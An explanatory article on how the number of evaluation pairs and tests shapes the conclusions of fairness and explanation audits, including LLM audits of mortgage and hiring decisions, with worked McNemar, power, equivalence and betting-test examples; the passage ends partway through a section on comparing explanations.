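# How the number of evaluation pairs and the number of tests affect the conclusions of fairness and explanation audits

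## What does a paired audit test, and what does "significant" mean?

A fairness audit tests whether a decision system treats groups of people differently. The system may be a loan officer, a hiring manager, a scoring formula or a large language model, the text-generating program behind chatbots. According to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered such studies in the 1970s to measure how the housing market treated minority buyers and renters. An explanation audit compares the reasons a system gives for its decisions about each group. In both kinds of audit, the auditor often finds or builds a pair of cases from different groups that are alike in the respects that should matter, runs both through the system and compares the results.

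Mortgage lending provides an example of each. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. One version kept the figures for the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents made up a large share. The other replaced them with figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The fairness half of the study compares the models' decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications after the swap. Auditors call such a difference between groups the gap.

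The explanation half compares a model's reasons for denial, using only applications that it denied in both versions. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found almost no difference. But for the New York Hispanic neighbourhoods, it gave the uninformative reason "Other" in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the swapped ones.

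### Where the pairs come from

An evaluation pair can consist of two real records, which makes it a matched pair. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) pick a person at random from one group and find the record in the other group with the closest input features. Half of the pairs start from each group. They then compare feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input influenced the decision. The advantage of matching is that both records are real, but it holds only recorded features constant, and only roughly, because the nearest record may still differ noticeably.

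An auditor creates a counterfactual pair by editing a single record. In the mortgage study, the type, purpose and size of the loan are the same in both versions, and so are the applicant's income, the share of it that goes towards debt, and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The two fields that change are the neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. Race itself does not appear, so the neighbourhood serves as a proxy for it. The control is much tighter than in a matched pair but still imperfect, since Agarwal and colleagues accepted a white neighbourhood whose relative income differed from the original's by up to 10%.

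Paired job applications are the best-known counterfactual pairs. In the early 2000s, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same design to fourteen language models, changing only the name within each pair and keeping education, work history, age and gender fixed. *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that an employer might be reacting to how familiar the name is, or to the social class it suggests, rather than to race.

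Some auditors send people. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman had 38 testers bargain at about 150 car dealerships, with age, education, clothes and script all held as equal as they could manage. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice had Black and white testers seek business loans at 50 bank branches. (The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* uses "matched pair" for two testers, not two records.)

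Discrimination can work through neighbourhood, dress or accent, so an auditor who holds all of these constant will probably understate it. The textbook chapter therefore interprets most paired audits as tests of blindness, which check whether the decision maker directly uses race or sex, and it warns against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

### Two hundred loan decisions

Suppose an auditor builds 200 counterfactual pairs of loan applications, each with a minority-neighbourhood version and a white-neighbourhood version, and a lender's model returns these decisions:

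| | White version approved | White version denied |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 120 | 6 |
| Minority version denied | 14 | 60 |

The model denied 74 minority versions (37%) and 66 white versions (33%), a gap of 4 percentage points. In 180 of the 200 pairs, both versions got the same decision, so those pairs add equally to both denial counts. The gap comes from the 20 discordant pairs, whose members received different decisions. The model denied only the minority version in 14 of them and only the white version in 6, and (14 − 6)/200 is 4%. The other 180 pairs affect the size of the gap because they are in the denominator, but they don't affect its direction.

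In a much larger audit, Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and only 1,396 were discordant. Of these, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

Could a split of 14 to 6 be luck? The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that the neighbourhood makes no difference to the chance of denial. If it is true, a discordant pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For 20 coin flips that means a split of 14 to 6 or worse, in either direction:

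$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.115$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. The auditor compares the p-value with a significance level, α, which is fixed in advance and usually 0.05, and calls the result significant if p is at or below α. So a split of 14 to 6 is not significant. If one discordant pair had gone the other way, making the split 15 to 5, p would have been 0.041 and the result would have been significant.

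A quicker, approximate form of the test compares $(14-6)^2/(14+6) = 3.2$ with a chi-squared distribution and gives p = 0.074. The two forms lead to the same conclusion here, but they don't always. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes a trial with 161 cancer patients in which 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The approximate test gives p = 0.033 and the exact test gives p = 0.053.

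*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a test can go wrong in an audit. A false positive means declaring a fair model unfair, and the significance level limits how often that happens over many uses of the test. A false negative means letting an unfair model pass. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the true gap has a stated size, and researchers often plan for 80%. The loan audit falls well short of that if, for example, seven in ten discordant pairs truly go against the minority version. With 20 discordant pairs, the exact test needs a split of at least 15 to 5 for significance, which would occur only about 42% of the time, so more than half of such audits would miss the bias.

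A 95% confidence interval is often more useful than the p-value. It contains every gap size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For the loan audit, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, and going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed 4-point gap gives an interval from −0.3 to 8.3 points. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals contain the true gap, but this doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

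The p-value is not the probability that the lender is fair either, since the calculation assumes fairness from the start. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, including that nobody chose to present the result because of its p-value. The coin-flip calculation also treats every pair as independent. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they computed their intervals by resampling whole postings.

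### "Not significant" does not mean "no difference"

The loan audit data do not support a conclusion of "no difference between neighbourhoods". The observed gap is 4 points, which the data support better than a gap of zero. The interval extends past 8 points, and a gap that large would mean about 800 extra denials for every 10,000 minority-neighbourhood applicants. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a p-value above 0.05 means only that zero is one of many gap sizes that the data fail to reject.

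Misreading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is very common. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers report non-significant results this way. How the result is presented makes some difference. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review research on Australian students in which 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, against 13% when they saw a confidence interval. An audit's rules can also include the misreading. Wang and colleagues class a model as procedurally fair whenever the p-value for their comparison of explanations exceeds 0.05.

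Some non-significant results are informative all the same. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2026. The estimate was 0.14 points in favour of Black names, with an interval from 0.48 points in their favour to 0.21 points against. That leaves very little room for a gap of any practical size, at least for a gap that these names would reveal. The loan audit gets the same label, "not significant", and leaves room for a large one. (GPT-5.4-mini had 1,775 discordant pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo. Changing the name altered its answers more often, just in no consistent direction, and a report that gives only the gap will hide this.)

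To claim that a gap is negligible, an auditor has to test that claim directly. An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest gap the auditor will treat as negligible, chosen in advance. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, and the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction. If both reject at the 0.05 level, the auditor concludes that the gap is smaller than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the loan audit fails the test because its 90% interval extends to about 7.6. The audit is therefore inconclusive, since it has shown neither that a gap exists nor that any gap is negligible.

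Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how much data it takes to rule out a disparity of a given size. They had five language models rank job applicants, credit applicants and emergency patients whose files differed systematically in quality, and rotated the names so that no group got the better files. For their margin, they used the largest disparity Martin Lukk had reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, 0.067 rank positions. Their first hiring estimate, comparing Black with white names, was +0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.20. The estimate was not significant, but the interval included the disparity they wanted to rule out. They then extended the hiring test substantially, which they disclose they decided to do after seeing the first estimate, and could bound any penalty at 0.052 positions, inside the margin. In lending and triage,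 the smallest effects their design could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so their data would neither detect nor exclude a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor should make fairness the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it establishes unfairness. They suggest that a company checking its own model might prefer to make unfairness the null hypothesis, so that it has to prove the model fair.

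### What the auditor decides before there is a verdict

Auditors choose how many pairs to test, and the number varies widely. Wang and colleagues used 100, Agarwal and colleagues used 8,373, and Gao and colleagues used 24,024 per model. Auditors also choose which pairs to include. Agarwal and colleagues dropped every application for which they could find no comparable white neighbourhood, which in Texas removed about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods. Results can also depend on the cue that signals the group. According to the literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that conclusions about bias changed in size, and even in direction, with the cue. The order of presentation can matter too. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first gave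 an advantage of 0.11 positions, about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

Auditors also choose cutoffs, such as the significance level and the share of residents at which a neighbourhood counts as belonging to a group. Agarwal and colleagues set that share at 50% for Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods but at 30% for Asian ones. An auditor of explanations may also count only the few highest-ranked features.

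Last, the auditor picks the groups and the metrics, and the number of tests multiplies with these choices. With five states, three group comparisons, four models and four sets of instructions, Agarwal and colleagues had 240 separate tests of decisions alone. Testing each of the nine denial reasons in the same way adds as many as 2,160 more.

These choices create two problems. First, the verdict depends on the amount of data. The 4-point gap that was not significant in 200 loan pairs would become significant with enough pairs, even though the lender's model had not changed. Second, the verdict depends on the number of tests. If each of 240 tests carries a 5% risk of a false positive, a perfectly fair set of models will still produce about 12 significant gaps.

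## How many pairs does an audit need, and why can the same gap pass or fail?

Suppose auditors test a hiring model on counterfactual pairs of applications. The model approves only the application from the first group in 12% of the pairs and only the one from the second group in 8%. It approves both in 40% and neither in 40%. The gap in approval rates is therefore 4 percentage points. All these percentages stay fixed while the number of pairs changes.

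Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first group's member gets approval, and c the number in which only the second group's does. The approximate form of McNemar's test is then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

(Squaring z gives the chi-squared figure from the loan audit.) A z of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05.

| Pairs | b | c | z | p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.37 | −4.7 to 12.7 points |
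| 500 | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 0.046 | 0.1 to 7.9 points |
| 2,000 | 240 | 160 | 4.00 | 0.00006 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |

The numerator b − c grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but the denominator grows only with the square root of that number. So z also grows with the square root, and going from 500 to 2,000 pairs doubles z. The p-value falls below 0.05 at about 480 pairs. For the same model and the same 4-point gap, an auditor with 400 pairs would get p = 0.07 and report no significant difference, while an auditor with 500 would report a significant one.

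At 500 pairs the exact and approximate forms of the test disagree, because the exact test gives p = 0.057 for a split of 60 to 40. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a real case of this in a comparison of two language models on 10,042 common-sense questions. Their accuracy differed by 0.46 points, with p = 0.049 on the approximate test and 0.054 on the exact one. (Kotawala and several other researchers in this section compare two models rather than two groups. Each question then yields a pair of answers, and the arithmetic is the same.)

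### Working out the number of pairs

In a real audit, the measured gap would vary from sample to sample rather than always being exactly 4 points, and a power calculation accounts for this.

Each pair scores +1 if only the first group's member is approved, −1 if only the second group's member is, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average score. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that if there is no true gap, the variance of a score equals the share of discordant pairs (those scoring +1 or −1). That share is 0.20 here, so with n pairs the standard error of the gap is √(0.20/n).

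To be significant, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all audits would fall short. For 80% of them to succeed, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting the 4-point gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

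$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.20}{0.04^2} \approx 980$$

Power is about 52% with 500 pairs and about 14% with 100. Kotawala's formulas imply that a result at exactly p = 0.05 has about half the pairs needed for 80% power, since (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49. If the true gap equals the measured one, a second audit of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching significance again.

A stricter significance level requires more pairs. An auditor who runs ten tests may divide α by ten to limit false findings. This replaces 1.96 with 2.81 and raises the number of pairs to about 1,660, roughly 70% more than a single test at the original α needs.

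Pairing greatly reduces the amount of data an audit needs. The hiring model approves 52% of one group and 48% of the other. To detect that difference with the same power, an auditor using two separate random samples instead of pairs would need about 2,450 applicants in each group. On a public leaderboard of language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. He also found that three of the five standard sample-size calculators he examined return the size of one group in an unpaired study, so a user who then applies the textbook adjustment for pairing gets half the correct number. In his example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between the paired answers, this mistake gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

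All of these formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test of academic knowledge, and found that four of the nine gaps were too small to detect with 80% power. Allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject raised the number to six. An auditor who builds four pairs from every job posting, as Gao and colleagues did, also has fewer independent pairs than the total number of pairs.

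Concordant pairs cost money and don't affect the test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend dropping test questions on which the two models are unlikely to disagree, and they cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the disagreements. A hiring auditor could do the same by leaving out very weak and very strong applications. But the auditor could then mislead readers about the size of the gap, because removing concordant pairs makes it larger. If the 500-pair audit contained only its 100 discordant pairs, z would still be 2.00, but the gap would be 20 percentage points instead of 4.

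### The smallest gap an audit can detect

Often the number of pairs is fixed by the budget or by the records available. The auditor can then turn the formula round and calculate the minimum detectable gap:

$$\text{minimum detectable gap} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\text{share of discordant pairs}}{n}}$$

For the hiring model, the smallest gap with at least an 80% chance of being statistically significant is 12.5 points with 100 pairs, 5.6 points with 500 and 2.8 points with 2,000. Smaller gaps can still be significant, but the probability is lower.

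The smallest gap an audit can detect depends on both the number of pairs and the share that are discordant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about long videos, works through a comparison on 200 questions in which 35 pairs of answers were discordant. They split 18 to 17, and the minimum detectable gap was 8.3 points. The loan audit also had 200 pairs, but only 20 were discordant, so its minimum detectable gap was 6.3 points. A small pilot to estimate the discordant share is worth running before paying for the full audit.

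*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between compressed language models and their originals routinely have too little statistical power, and proposes that researchers state in advance the smallest difference they could detect. This would help readers of fairness audits too, because a finding of no significant gap is much more informative if the audit could have detected a gap of 3 points than if it could only have detected one of 12.

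Some rules pass a model whenever p is above 0.05, like the one Wang and colleagues use for explanations. Under such a rule, a company can improve its chance of passing by testing fewer pairs.

### When almost any gap is significant

Large audits have the opposite problem, because even a very small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose the hiring model approves only the first group's member in 10.2% of pairs and only the second group's in 9.8%. With 50,000 pairs, this 0.4-point gap gives a z of 2.00 and a p of 0.046, the same as the 4-point gap with 500 pairs. An auditor can easily reach 50,000 pairs if querying the language model is cheap, and with a million pairs the minimum detectable gap would be about 0.13 points. Kübler and colleagues report that their version of McNemar's test can flag an accuracy loss of just 0.3% as significant.

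A gap of 0.4 percentage points means 40 fewer approvals for every 10,000 applicants from the second group, which some people would consider serious. The p-value doesn't measure whether a gap this size matters, so the auditor needs a margin.

The two one-sided tests for equivalence compare (m − g)/s and (m + g)/s with 1.645, where m is the margin, g the measured gap and s its standard error. In the 50,000-pair audit, the standard error is 0.2 points. With a margin of 1 point, the ratios are 3.0 and 7.0, so both tests pass. The gap is therefore significantly smaller than the margin, although it is also significantly different from zero.

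If the margin is 2 points in the original 4-point example, 500 pairs are too few to tell whether the gap exceeds it. The 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points, so the gap is significantly different from zero but could be below the margin. With 2,000 pairs, the interval runs from 2.4 to 5.6 points, entirely above the margin. More pairs therefore help the auditor determine whether the gap is large enough to matter, whereas a test against zero will reject for any gap, however small, given enough pairs.

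Showing that a gap is small takes a lot of data. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how much for models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. Developers often describe a compressed model as equivalent to the original because its score is within a fraction of a point. Singh audited 16 such claims, and none of them stated a margin in advance. His formula for the number of test questions is

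$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \times \text{share of discordant pairs}}{m^2}$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original and compressed models typically differed in correctness on 14% of the questions. At that rate, the formula gives 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

These counts are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. When the true difference is zero, a chance deviation in either direction can make the equivalence test fail, and the probability of passing both of its one-sided tests is only about 60%. Reaching 80% requires replacing the 0.84 in the formula with 1.28, which raises the number of questions needed for a 2-point margin to about 3,000. The number needed still grows with the inverse square of the margin.

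Under the corrected formula, an auditor would need about 4,300 pairs to show that the hiring model's gap is below 2 points if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 1 point, the auditor would need about 12,400 pairs because the gap is closer to the 2-point margin. Singh points out that the required number grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

His data also show that a small net difference can hide much larger changes in which questions a model gets right. Across 1,707 comparisons of a model with its baseline on one task, the typical share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical difference in score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. This is a good reason for fairness auditors to publish b and c as well as the gap.

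### Small samples exaggerate gaps

Many auditors report the absolute size of a gap and ignore its direction, which biases the result upwards. If a system is fair, random variation will produce gaps in favour of one group in some samples and the other group in others, and over many audits these positive and negative gaps average out to zero. Absolute values can't cancel, so their average is above zero.

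The bias can be large. Suppose a system approves exactly half of each of two groups, and an auditor draws a separate random sample of 100 people from each. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or 7.1 percentage points. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the auditor should expect to measure an absolute gap of about 5.6 points even though the true gap is zero. With 1,000 people per group, the expected gap is 1.8 points.

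Pairing reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the hiring audit with 100 pairs, a fair model with the same share of discordant pairs (20%) would still show an absolute gap of about 3.6 points on average. The measured gap of 4 points is barely larger than that.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that sampling noise inflates the usual summaries of disparity across many groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. Splitting the same data into more groups makes each group smaller and the exaggeration worse. With ten groups of 100 people and a true approval rate of 50% in every group, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 15 percentage points on average. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age groups merely because there are more languages.

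The bias is known exactly for one summary, the variance of the group rates. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the average sampling variance of the group rates, so Lum and colleagues estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a further correction because the usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from observed data that already contain sampling noise, which adds a second round of noise. In a simulation with 100 equally treated groups of 50 people, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero. After correction for both rounds of noise, they contained it 99.7% of the time.

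The correction changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on records from the 1994 US census and compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, across race and age groups. Some groups were tiny, such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which an auditor would read as clear evidence of disparity, but the corrected intervals included zero.

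Averaging repeated audits doesn't remove the bias, because every audit is biased in the same direction. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example in which an organisation updates a model and wants to know whether its gap has changed. The old model has no true gap, with rates of 50% in groups of 500 and 2,000 people, but the absolute gap measured in an audit will average 1.99 points. The updated model has a true gap of 5 points, which is far enough from zero that the bias is only 0.04 points. On average, the auditor will therefore measure an increase of about 3 points when the true increase is 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more precise, but it stays centred on about 3. When an audit compares two groups named in advance, the simplest remedy is to keep the sign of the gap instead of taking its absolute value.

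### Groups of very different sizes

Auditors can't always build counterfactual pairs, particularly when they need to know the true outcome for each person. They then compare separate samples, and the smaller group usually limits what they can detect. In 2023 Singh and colleagues found little guidance on sample sizes for common fairness metrics and supplied a formula:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\left(\dfrac{\sigma_1^2}{p_1}+\dfrac{\sigma_2^2}{1-p_1}\right)}{(\tau-U)^2}$$

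Here n is the total number of people, p₁ is the share of the sample from group 1, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the metric in each group. The auditor expects a gap of τ and will tolerate a gap of U, which may be zero. The z terms are the usual 1.96 and 0.84. Auditors need the fewest people when they divide the sample between the groups in proportion to σ₁ and σ₂. For approval rates, σ₁ and σ₂ are usually similar, so the best split is close to half and half, even if one group is a small minority of the population.

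Their worked example is a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. It gave a positive prediction to 34.8% of Black people and 44.0% of white people. Detecting that gap takes 855 people if the sample is split between the two groups in the best proportion. Black people made up about 7% of the data, so an auditor who drew people at random would need about 3,200 by the same formula.

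The number of people needed also depends on the metric. The gap in true positive rates was larger, at 11 points, but detecting it takes 1,379 people because only those who earn more than $50,000 count towards it. For a gap of 0.3 points in the share of negative predictions that are correct, the formula gives 846,671 people.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined audits that test many groupings of very different sizes. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 medical prediction tasks and divided them along 15 axes, such as income, insurance, race and sex. For each axis, they measured the largest difference between any two groups in true positive or false positive rate. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. They also calculated a minimum detectable gap for each axis from the number of patients in its smallest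 group who had the condition.

The largest gaps had the least evidence behind them. Combinations of race and insurance showed an average gap of 70 percentage points, more than any single axis, but their smallest group had about three patients with the condition. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test combinations, so these gaps have no p-values. Some of the 70 points is probably the exaggeration that Lum and colleagues describe, because the gap is the largest difference among 14 groups.

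Among the axes they did test, race had a gap of 27 points and was significant in 11 of the 16 tasks. Food security had a smaller gap, 19 points, but was significant in all 16. The smallest food security group had 123 patients with the condition, while the smallest racial group had nine. The age gap of 11 points was never significant, but the minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the audit could easily have missed a real difference. The ratio of each gap to its minimum detectable gap predicted the number of significant results better than the raw gap did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.56.

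By this measure, 12 of the 15 axes were underpowered, meaning that the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable one. But this label is too pessimistic, because seven of the 12 were significant in all 16 tasks, which would be very unlikely if power were low. One likely reason is that Roy and colleagues calculated the minimum from patients with the condition, while a gap can also come from false positives among the far more numerous patients without it. The patients are simulated, so the results show how an audit behaves but not how large the disparities are in real hospitals.

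### Adding pairs until the result is significant

Collecting more pairs and testing again only because the first test wasn't significant raises the false-positive rate above 5%. For example, an auditor who gets p = 0.07 with 400 pairs might collect another 100 to increase power and then retest, but would have stopped at 400 if the first result had been significant.

Suppose the hiring model is fair and the auditor tests after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 pairs. Chance makes z drift up and down as the data accumulate, and each test is another opportunity to catch it beyond 1.96. Once that happens the auditor stops, so z has no chance to drift back. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the probability of at least one false positive for tests at equal intervals:

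| Number of looks at the data | Probability of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

So an auditor with enough time and money to keep adding pairs and retesting will eventually find a significant gap in any fair system. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* shows how these false positives build up in a million simulated studies with no true effect, each starting with 6 participants and testing again after every new one up to 30. The tutorial notes that researchers often regard the practice as legitimate. Vohra and Ravikiran extended their hiring test after seeing the first estimate, which raises a related concern, so it matters that they disclosed it.

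Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter significance level at each. For five looks, the level is 0.0158. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with an analysis after about every 25 patients. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single planned analysis. Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

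Dividing 0.05 by five would give 0.01, which is stricter than necessary. As Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, explain, successive looks include many of the same people, so they are not independent chances of error. Medical researchers now treat such plans as standard practice, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting randomised trials, expects them to be in the trial protocol. (It gives a false-positive rate of about 19% for five looks, which is Pocock's figure for ten.)

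### Testing by betting

Planned looks suit a trial with a known end date. They are awkward for a regulator who monitors a lending model month after month and wants to act as soon as the evidence is good enough. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every pair and stop at any time. The auditor plays a betting game against the claim that the system is fair:

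1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair, choose a bet λ between −1 and 1, using only the results of earlier pairs. A positive λ is a bet that the system favours the first group.
3. Look at the two decisions and count an approval as 1 and a denial as 0. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × (first decision − second decision).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, stop and declare the system unfair. Otherwise return to step 2.

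In the hiring example, suppose the auditor bets λ = 0.2 every time. A pair in which only the first group's member gets approval multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a pair in which only the second group's member does multiplies it by 0.8. Concordant pairs leave it unchanged. If 100 pairs include 12 of the first kind and 8 of the second, the wealth is 1.5. After 500 pairs at the same rate it is 7.5, still short of 20, although an ordinary McNemar test at that point would give p = 0.046. The wealth typically passes 20 at around 750 pairs, and after 2,000 it is above 3,000.

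The guarantee holds because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If the system is fair, the average wealth of a large number of such auditors stays at 1, however they choose their bets. If more than 5% of them reached 20 and stopped there, their wealth alone would bring the average above 20 × 5% = 1, because nobody's wealth can be negative. So at most 5% of auditors of a fair system will ever reach 20, no matter how often they check or how long they continue. This result is Ville's inequality.

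The bet of 0.2 was the best possible for this example, but a real auditor wouldn't know it in advance. Chugg and colleagues start with λ = 0 and update it after each pair with a standard learning rule, so the bets adapt to the direction and size of the gap. If a true gap exists, the test will eventually detect it. The expected number of pairs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, as it does for an ordinary test.

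Because the test can run indefinitely, it will eventually detect even trivial gaps, so a tolerance is just as important here. The auditor can split the initial stake between two bets, one that the first group's advantage exceeds the tolerance and one that the second group's does. The auditor declares a violation once either half has grown fortyfold. How long that takes depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance.

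If the audit's budget runs out before the wealth reaches 20, Chugg and colleagues allow one final step. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and declares the system unfair if the wealth is at least 20 times that number. With a wealth of 7.5, the auditor would declare the system unfair 37.5% of the time. The step is statistically valid, but a company might reasonably object to a verdict that depends on a random draw.

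Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating the permutation test at the same significance level produced far too many false positives. Halving the level for each new batch of data fixed this but made the test slow. Betting almost always detected unfair models sooner at any given false-positive rate. However, a test that stays valid at any stopping time is less sensitive than a single test of fixed size. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, using such a test roughly doubled the threshold for a significant result.

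Later work aims to reduce the number of queries further. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, with versions for auditors who see only a system's decisions and for those who see more detailed output, such as scores. Scores contain more information than yes-or-no decisions, but a test based on them is only a proxy for a test of the decisions applicants actually receive.

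## What happens when explanations are compared on a chosen number of matched pairs?

An auditor of explanations has to compare lists of numbers rather than yes-or-no decisions. Wang and colleagues, whose rule passes a model whenever p exceeds 0.05, give a detailed example of how to do this. They define group procedural fairness as similar reasoning about similar people from two groups, and they turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

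1. Build 100 matched pairs, 50 starting from each group. The closest match is the person at the shortest Euclidean distance, after scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1.
2. Compute feature attributions for everyone in the pairs, using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature moved the model's output away from its average.
3. Measure how far the 100 explanations from one group are, as a set, from the 100 explanations from the other.
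4. Shuffle the group labels many times and record how often a shuffle produces a distance at least as large. That share is a p-value, and it serves as the score.

The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two identical explanations a similarity of 1 and two very different ones a similarity near 0. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate from samples, which in words is

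$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{average similarity within group 1} + \text{average similarity within group 2} - 2 \times \text{average similarity across groups}$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each group and across them, the result is zero, but if the similarity across groups falls to 0.5, the result is 0.2. MMD can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. For example, if income has an attribution of 0 for every man, +1 for half the women and −1 for the other half, the average is 0 for both groups even though their explanations differ.

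The drawback of MMD is that it has no natural unit. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that MMD values are not comparable across kernels, so an auditor can't say whether 0.2 is a lot. A p-value avoids this problem. According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), a permutation test like the one in step 4 also keeps its false-positive rate at any sample size, if the group labels are interchangeable when there is no real difference. Independent samples meet this condition but matched pairs don't, which affects the scores a great deal.

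### Unfair models pass when the audit is small

Wang and colleagues tried the method on one synthetic and eight real datasets. On each, they trained one neural network that they expected to be fair, using only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and one that they made unfair. They then ran the method with 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 pairs. The fair models' scores stayed relatively stable, but the method detected the unfair models only as the number of pairs grew. Wang and colleagues settled on 100 pairs as a compromise between reliability and computing time.

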